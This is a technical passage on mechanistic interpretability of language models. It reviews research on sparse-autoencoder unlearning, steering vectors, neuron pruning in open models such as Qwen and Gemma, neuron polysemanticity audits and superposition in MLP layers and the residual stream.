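Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions that the first model very probably had not answered correctly by guessing.

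The first test used a single feature in the residual stream after layer 9 of 18. The feature was active on text about evolution and natural selection, with a maximum activation of 10.88 on the hazardous material. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats a probability above 0.99.

Next they replaced the activation with a fixed negative number wherever the feature was active. The probability of the right answer began to fall when that number was between −10 and −15. At around −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99, while its loss on ordinary web text hardly changed. The model now failed in 19 of the 24 orders. For many features picked at random, the same change either had no such effect or caused much more damage elsewhere.

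Zeroing the feature failed, which suggests that the model didn't need it, at least at this layer, to answer the question. Other features could have carried the same information. Forcing the activation to −20 does more than remove the feature. If the feature's normal activation is 10 and its direction has a dot product of 0.1 with another feature's direction, removing it changes the other feature's reading by 1, while forcing it to −20 changes that reading by 3. The autoencoder never produces negative activations, so the intervention also puts the model in a state that may never have occurred in training. By Li and Janson's distinction, much of the effect could be spoofing, and we'd expect a false signal to produce a confident wrong answer.

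For the second model, Farrell and colleagues selected features that were common in hazardous text and rare in Wikipedia, and made 10, 20 or 50 of them negative at once. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which retrains some of the model's weights to distort its activations on hazardous text. Both methods could remove about the same number of right answers. The feature method did more damage to unrelated multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as history and geography, but seemed to raise the loss on web text less. They didn't include a version that silenced units, so their results don't show whether features work better than units.

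To check whether the feature directions mattered, they also tried pushing the activations along a random feature's direction, instead of the chosen feature's own, whenever the chosen feature was active. In the second model, this made unlearning much less effective and increased the loss on web text. In the first model, random directions worked about as well, possibly because the autoencoder served mainly to detect biology questions and any large disturbance was then enough to spoil the answers.

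*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that making the intervention conditional preserves harmless knowledge better than both the original feature method and the retraining method. But these interventions don't change the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without them gets the knowledge back. The method is therefore mainly useful when people can reach the model only through a company's servers.

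Retraining a model to remove knowledge isn't necessarily more permanent. Farrell and colleagues cite a finding by Arditi and Chughtai that projecting a single direction out of all the intermediate activations of a model retrained in this way restores a significant part of its lost knowledge. In that case, the direction carried the disturbance that was hiding the answers.

### Missing, split and random features

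Sparse autoencoders don't reproduce activations exactly. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used, the error made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, roughly estimated that replacing a layer's activations with the best reconstructions then available could make a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Nanda replied that it is difficult to convert worse predictions into an equivalent reduction in training computation, and that autoencoders might still be useful despite their errors.

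When suppressing a feature, we can avoid most of this problem by keeping the original vector and subtracting only that feature, as Marks and colleagues did. The error then stays in the vector unchanged, so any part of the feature that is in the error also remains.

An autoencoder can also split one feature of the network into several. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) encountered this when it pooled the features of eight autoencoders and removed the 20 most related to gender. With independently trained autoencoders, this worked worse than the baselines, probably because the pool contained more than 20 near-copies of the gender feature. Training each autoencoder on what the previous ones had missed worked better, since it discourages copies.

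Projection works better than subtraction when a learned direction has near-copies. If two learned directions have a dot product of 0.9, projecting out one also removes 81 percent of the other, while subtracting the estimated amount of one leaves the other in place. Damaging overlapping features is normally a fault of projection, but it helps when those features are pieces of the same thing.

A more basic doubt is whether the learned features are the network's own. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so high scores don't show that the learned directions belong to the network.

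Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, including models with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and tried to recognize from the descriptions where the features were active. For the larger Pythia models, it did about as well with random weights as with trained ones. This may be because text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is absent most of the time, and a random network preserves much of that structure.

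But in trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as abstract features should, while in random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues also found that scores differed more clearly between trained and random models when the models were small, in line with Bricken and colleagues' earlier result from a one-layer transformer.

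A direction that gets a good description may be nearly useless for suppression. Among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cos² of only about 0.015 with it, so projecting that direction out would leave about 98.5 percent of the feature's squared length. The profession classifier result is better evidence for learned features than any description score, because removing those features had the intended effect on new data.

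### One steering vector for four tasks

So far we have assumed that a direction has one meaning and that moving further along it strengthens that meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges this assumption with two experiments on steering. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior, for example to make its answers more negative in tone.

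In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector v and four numbers. Adding v times each number steered the model towards a different task, so a larger amount of the same direction produced a different behavior instead of a stronger version of the same one. In the second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steered the model well towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. This contradicts the assumption that features combine by addition.

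Optimized vectors may be unlike anything a model produces on its own. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that nobody has defined "natural" precisely enough to exclude these vectors while admitting the usual ones. Vectors from autoencoders, or from averaging activations over examples, are artificial too, and Hewitt says that optimized vectors steer better. This is a fair challenge to anyone who trusts a direction because it steers a model well, but a vector can control a model effectively without being part of how the model normally represents anything.

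Nor does the experiment show that ordinary activations aren't sums of feature directions. Later layers are nonlinear, and a few ReLU neurons are enough to make them respond to only one range of strengths. For example, if α is the strength of the vector, the combination

ReLU(α − 1) − 2ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

equals 1 when α is 2, and 0 when α is below 1 or above 3. Four such combinations, centered on 2, 4, 6 and 8, would give one direction four separate effects. The layer that holds the direction could still be perfectly linear. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and objects to relying on all of them being so.

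The benchmark offers some support for this caution. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the digit that a model carries when adding two-digit numbers, every method did poorly, and they suggested that the model might represent the digit nonlinearly or not at all. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions to define features. These improvements are suggestive, but a flexible enough function might also learn to produce the right answers in a way the model itself doesn't use.

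Hewitt's result affects each kind of suppression differently. Forcing a feature to a negative value is the riskiest, because −5 and −20 could have unrelated effects, and we learn little about one strength by testing another. Weakening a feature by half could also change the behavior unexpectedly. Projection always sets the component along the direction to zero, so there is no strength to choose. But if we found the direction by steering and the model doesn't normally use it, projecting it out won't remove the behavior that the direction can produce.

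## Silencing most of the neurons in current language models

Experimenters can also silence nearly all of a model's neurons at once, leaving only the most active ones. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire did this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Another block, the shared expert, runs on every token.

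In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, repeating the selection for every token. They left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

This result is about what a model loses when neurons are silenced. The inputs that activate a neuron may not match what it writes to the residual stream. For example, the "John" neuron in Llama activates for both hacking and scripture but writes one word. In Pythia, silencing most of the neurons that accurately detect German had no noticeable effect.

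### Why weak activations test for spread-out features

A feature spread over a whole layer contributes only a little to each unit, so much of it lies in weak activations. If each feature had a random direction over the 4,096 units and many features were present at once, the strongest 7.8 percent of activations would hold about 38 percent of the activation vector's squared length. Zeroing the rest would reduce each feature's reading to about 38 percent of its normal value on average, and interference would grow by about 60 percent relative to the signal. The same damage would occur in every layer, so a model that stored its features this way would very probably get much worse. The small rise in loss is therefore good evidence that Qwen doesn't spread its features evenly over whole layers.

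The test is much less informative about features spread over small groups of neurons. In a hypothetical layer with 4,096 neurons and 40,960 features, each feature switches on its own random set of six neurons, and later neurons recognize it when all six are on. Each neuron belongs to 60 of these sets on average. If the features present on a token switch on 320 neurons, an absent feature has all six of its neurons on with probability (320/4,096)⁶, about 2 in 10 million. Across all the absent features, later neurons would recognize one by mistake only about once in 100 tokens.

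Silencing all but the strongest 320 neurons would not change this layer's output, because the others are already at zero. A layer can therefore pass the test perfectly even if it has ten times as many features as neurons.

### What a small average loss can hide

As with the bed unit in the image network, a small average change can hide serious damage in a few cases. If the model's loss was 2 before the neurons were silenced, a 2.9 percent increase is 0.058. That average could come from an increase of 5 on 1.2 percent of tokens and no change on the rest. An increase of 5 means that the model gives the correct token about 1/150 of the probability it gave before.

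Suppose a feature matters on only one token in 10,000. If removing it raised the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005. The model could lose more than 100 such features, each needed on different tokens, without raising the average loss by more than the 2.9 percent. A rare feature that strongly activates a single neuron would be preserved, because the experimenters chose neurons separately for each token. Features that depend on weak activations are at risk.

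There is a hint that the average did hide something. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning by putting back "double-negative" activations, which suggests that the cut had damaged reasoning. The name presumably refers to the two readings that a gated neuron takes of the residual stream, g and u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU resembles ReLU but is slightly negative when g is negative, never below −0.28. If both readings are negative, the activation is positive but usually weak, so a rule that keeps only strong activations tends to delete it.

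The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked what text the Goodfire results came from and suggested repeating the tests on less ordinary material, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random words, system prompts and attempts to bypass its safeguards. A model could need different neurons for these, or more of them, and an average over ordinary text would barely reflect the difference.

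### Larger models need more neurons per token

The 92.2 percent figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every MLP neuron runs on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to be kept to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent.

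In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
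| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

As Gemma 3 models get larger, their total number of neurons grows 36-fold, while the number needed grows 20.5-fold. The number needed would stay constant if every token involved a fixed number of features with one neuron each, and would grow in proportion to the total if features were always spread evenly over whole layers. Gemma 3 falls between these two cases.

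The rise makes large models harder to understand, because anyone explaining a single prediction has more neurons to account for. But it isn't much evidence for superposition. Because a larger model can detect more about the same token and has more layers in which to do it, it would use more neurons even if each had only one function.

The dense results are also a weaker test of spread-out features than the Qwen result. If features had random directions, keeping the strongest 37.9 percent of activations would preserve about 86 percent of each feature's signal, and keeping 21.5 percent would preserve about 67 percent. The smallest Gemma could therefore store features this way and probably not be harmed much by the cut.

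Even for the model that Goodfire tested, the percentage depends on which neurons are counted. The shared expert was left untouched, so all of its neurons were kept. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent. These percentages imply that the shared expert has about 500 neurons per layer, more than the 320 kept across all the chosen experts. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss, so it doesn't need the whole shared expert either.

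Individual neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also represent fewer features. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained probes on small sets of neurons and found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The difference was larger when the router chose a smaller proportion of the experts. This fits an earlier prediction by Elhage and colleagues that such models should have less superposition.

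Some of this selectivity may come from the router. An expert that receives mostly computer code can hardly contain a neuron that responds to both code and poetry, because it receives little poetry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't yet repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

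### Circuits made of neurons

Pruning every layer tests how many neurons a model needs for text in general. Arora and colleagues tested how many it needs for one ability, choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They used the hidden neurons inside MLP layers. Marks and colleagues had studied the same task with other units, and had needed far more of them than autoencoder features.

They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of examples for each kind. The sentences in a pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, as in "The parents" and "The parent". For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much its change in activation between the two sentences affected the model's preference for the right verb form. They kept the neurons with the largest effects and set all the other neurons to their average activations. They then measured

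faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

where m is the lead of the correct verb form in logits. The three values are for the model with only the chosen neurons working normally, with none of them working normally, and with all of them. A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen neurons, called a circuit, do as well as the full set. The reverse test sets the circuit to its averages and leaves the other neurons alone. If the same formula then gives 0, the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

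About 200 neurons, less than 0.05 percent of Llama's roughly 460,000 MLP neurons, came close to the ideal result on both tests with 40 new pairs. The researchers counted a neuron separately at each token, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP output coordinates, and about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

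Part of the improvement came from a better way of estimating each neuron's effect. With the older method, integrated gradients, neurons had performed somewhat worse than autoencoder features. The new method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that match its behavior on the given input. Some of the apparent spread across neurons had therefore come from choosing the wrong ones.

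The count of 200 is low partly because the other neurons are set to their averages. These averages retain whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next, so the circuit needs to supply only the difference between singular and plural. Setting the other neurons to zero would be a harsher test.

Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons that handled the step from city to state when a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city. Changing those neurons changed the answer. This is evidence that a few neurons can carry out a specific step, but a neuron in one circuit could also belong to many others, including circuits for unrelated tasks.

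### What makes a neuron activate

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output to find out how many functions it has. They repeated this on different texts and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Two texts on unrelated subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron performs the same function in both.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few modes, including a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", which may explain the connection. Cammarata describes another neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

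Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These extremes make up 6 percent of a neuron's activations, close to the 7.8 percent left after the pruning.

They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, a judge that errs 5 percent of the time in both directions would be right about only 2 percent of the passages it picked out. Heap and colleagues' work is another reason for caution, since descriptions of autoencoder features predicted activations about as well in their random networks as in trained models.

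A simulation tested the descriptions more directly. The researchers silenced a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that the method could have repaired. A description that captured only a superficial pattern would be unlikely to do so well. The remaining 27 percent could come from functions that the description missed, or from errors in predicting activation strength.

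Models could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description includes a real trigger but doesn't rule out others, because a neuron with two unrelated functions would respond strongly to a good example of either.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models. This is hard to reconcile with the difference Herbst and colleagues found between the two types, though they used a different measure.

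The estimates were far lower in 2023. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in an OpenAI project that Cammarata started. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the models.

Cammarata says the new figure depends on how many weak activations you include and on what you count as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its supposedly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat". The analysis tool missed this connection because it considered only the preceding text. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

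A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. If 90 percent of poles have a single function and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles will have a single function in about 81 percent of neurons. Even then, the two functions may be unrelated. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that the two readings of a gated neuron have four possible combinations of signs, and that these combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

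This is the smallest case of superposition from the toy models, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. If the two poles of every neuron represented unrelated features, a layer would hold twice as many features as neurons. An audit of individual poles would find no mixing, but silencing any neuron would remove two features. To rule this out, we would need to know how often a neuron's two poles are related.

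### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the output vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. When they moved the outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

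A low rate of mixed outputs is good evidence against a simple form of superposition, in which one neuron's output vector is a sum of several unrelated feature directions. But it doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when its activation is negative, because such a neuron never adds both on the same token.

In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. They chose neurons by what activates each one and what it outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples, which can use information that the chosen neurons don't supply. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

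### Superposition in the residual stream

If MLP neurons mostly have one function each, superposition may be concentrated in the residual stream. Linsefors's argument for this division applies to well-trained transformers near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity does not have to compress features anywhere.

The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A neuron reading the stream therefore picks up interference from features it doesn't need. If the neuron also represented several features, it would add more false signals for later layers to read. Linsefors thinks that this would make the model too noisy, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it.

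The toy experiments on computation only partly support the argument about noise. The network that Bhagat and colleagues re-examined lost its advantage once they removed the unintended mixing of its inputs, which is consistent with Linsefors's position. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got neurons to share features by penalizing large errors more heavily. A language model's loss, −log p, has no upper limit and also penalizes some large errors heavily, so we can't assume that it would discourage sharing as squared error did.

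Linsefors also relies on VPD, a method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) that breaks a model's parameters into components. The model used fewer MLP components than it had MLP neurons. If a layer computed several separate functions per neuron, we might expect more components than neurons. The strength of this evidence depends on whether VPD finds all the functions, because it could merge several into one component or miss rare ones.

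Turner, Wu and Batson showed how a crowded stream produces false signals in a language model they trained. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Transformer Circuits Thread in August 2026, describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional stream. They approximated its MLP layer with 4,096 learned features, which they expected to be less polysemantic than its neurons. They then calculated the direct effect of each input or feature on every feature or output it could influence. These effects are called virtual weights because the model never stores them separately.

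The direct connections from 5,120 possible inputs (tokens and positions) to 4,096 output tokens have about 21 million virtual weights. These connections all pass through the 256 dimensions of the stream, so the matrices that produce the weights contain only about 2.4 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight independently, and some take large values that serve no purpose.

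For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token in the prompt is "IN", and the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths through the model outweigh its effect. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior, and the weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful whenever it had any effect.

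They found helpful and harmful virtual weights at all sizes, so a large one isn't necessarily important. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. The ones with the most effect were overwhelmingly helpful. But even after this pruning, there seemed to be more helpful virtual weights than parameters in the original model.

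A word may rank near the top of the list for a neuron's output vector only because the word's direction overlaps with the direction the model uses. The neuron would then appear to write two unrelated concepts when only one of them matters. Silencing the neuron on real text and measuring the effect would help show which one matters.

The study supports the idea that there is interference in the stream, but not Linsefors's view that MLP neurons are free of superposition. Turner and colleagues describe neurons as polysemantic and found their learned features easier to interpret than neurons. But their model was tiny, and each of its neurons may have represented many more features than neurons in current models do.

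### The case for superposition among MLP neurons

Nearly all of these measurements are consistent with superposition, because features may be spread over groups of neurons small enough to survive pruning, as in the layer with six neurons per feature. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) gives some evidence that groups matter. It describes features as sparse combinations of neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these combinations steered the models better than both autoencoder features and directions found by comparing average activations on two sets of examples.

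Related features often reused the same groups of neurons. This fits a code in which several neurons jointly specify a concept, but it fits less well with the idea that features share neurons because they rarely occur together. In the invented layer, each neuron helps represent 60 random features, so its strong activations should look like an arbitrary mixture. The audits by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues found few neurons like that.

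A better version of the argument places the overlapping features among the weaker activations. A 2022 paper in Transformer Circuits Thread introduced SoLU, an activation function that suppresses weak activations when others are strong. SoLU made neurons look more interpretable, but it may also have split features into two tiers. First-tier features line up with neurons and dominate whenever they are present, so second-tier features, which are spread over many neurons, have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active.

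Pruning experiments could easily fail to detect a second tier like this. Tigges and colleagues kept a fixed number of neurons per layer on every token, however weak the strongest ones were, so the 320 neurons kept on a token without any first-tier features would include much of the second tier. Pruning would remove the second tier on tokens with many first-tier features, where that tier would have had little effect anyway. Tests that use only a neuron's strongest activations would also miss the second tier, just as they would have missed the secondary features in the toy absolute-value network.

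Defenders can also point to the number of facts a model knows. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct, without training, an MLP that stores F facts using on the order of F log F parameters, the best rate that information theory allows. Ignoring constant factors, a million facts would take about 20 million parameters. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has about 12,000 parameters, so roughly 1,600 neurons would be enough, at about 600 facts per neuron.

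Earlier studies that Garcia and colleagues cite found that trained language models also store facts at close to the best possible rate, so the models must share neurons between facts. But a fact need not be a feature with its own direction. Thirty neurons that are each on or off have about a billion possible combinations, so neurons for properties such as "Colombian" and "novelist" could together pick out far more answers than there are neurons, even if each neuron represented only one property.

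Experimenters could look for the second tier by silencing a neuron only on tokens where its description does not predict activity, and recording the loss on each token. If those activations are noise, the loss should hardly change, or even fall a little, but if they carry other features, it should rise on particular kinds of text unrelated to the description. Because several neurons may carry the same feature, experimenters would also need to silence groups of neurons that are weakly active together.
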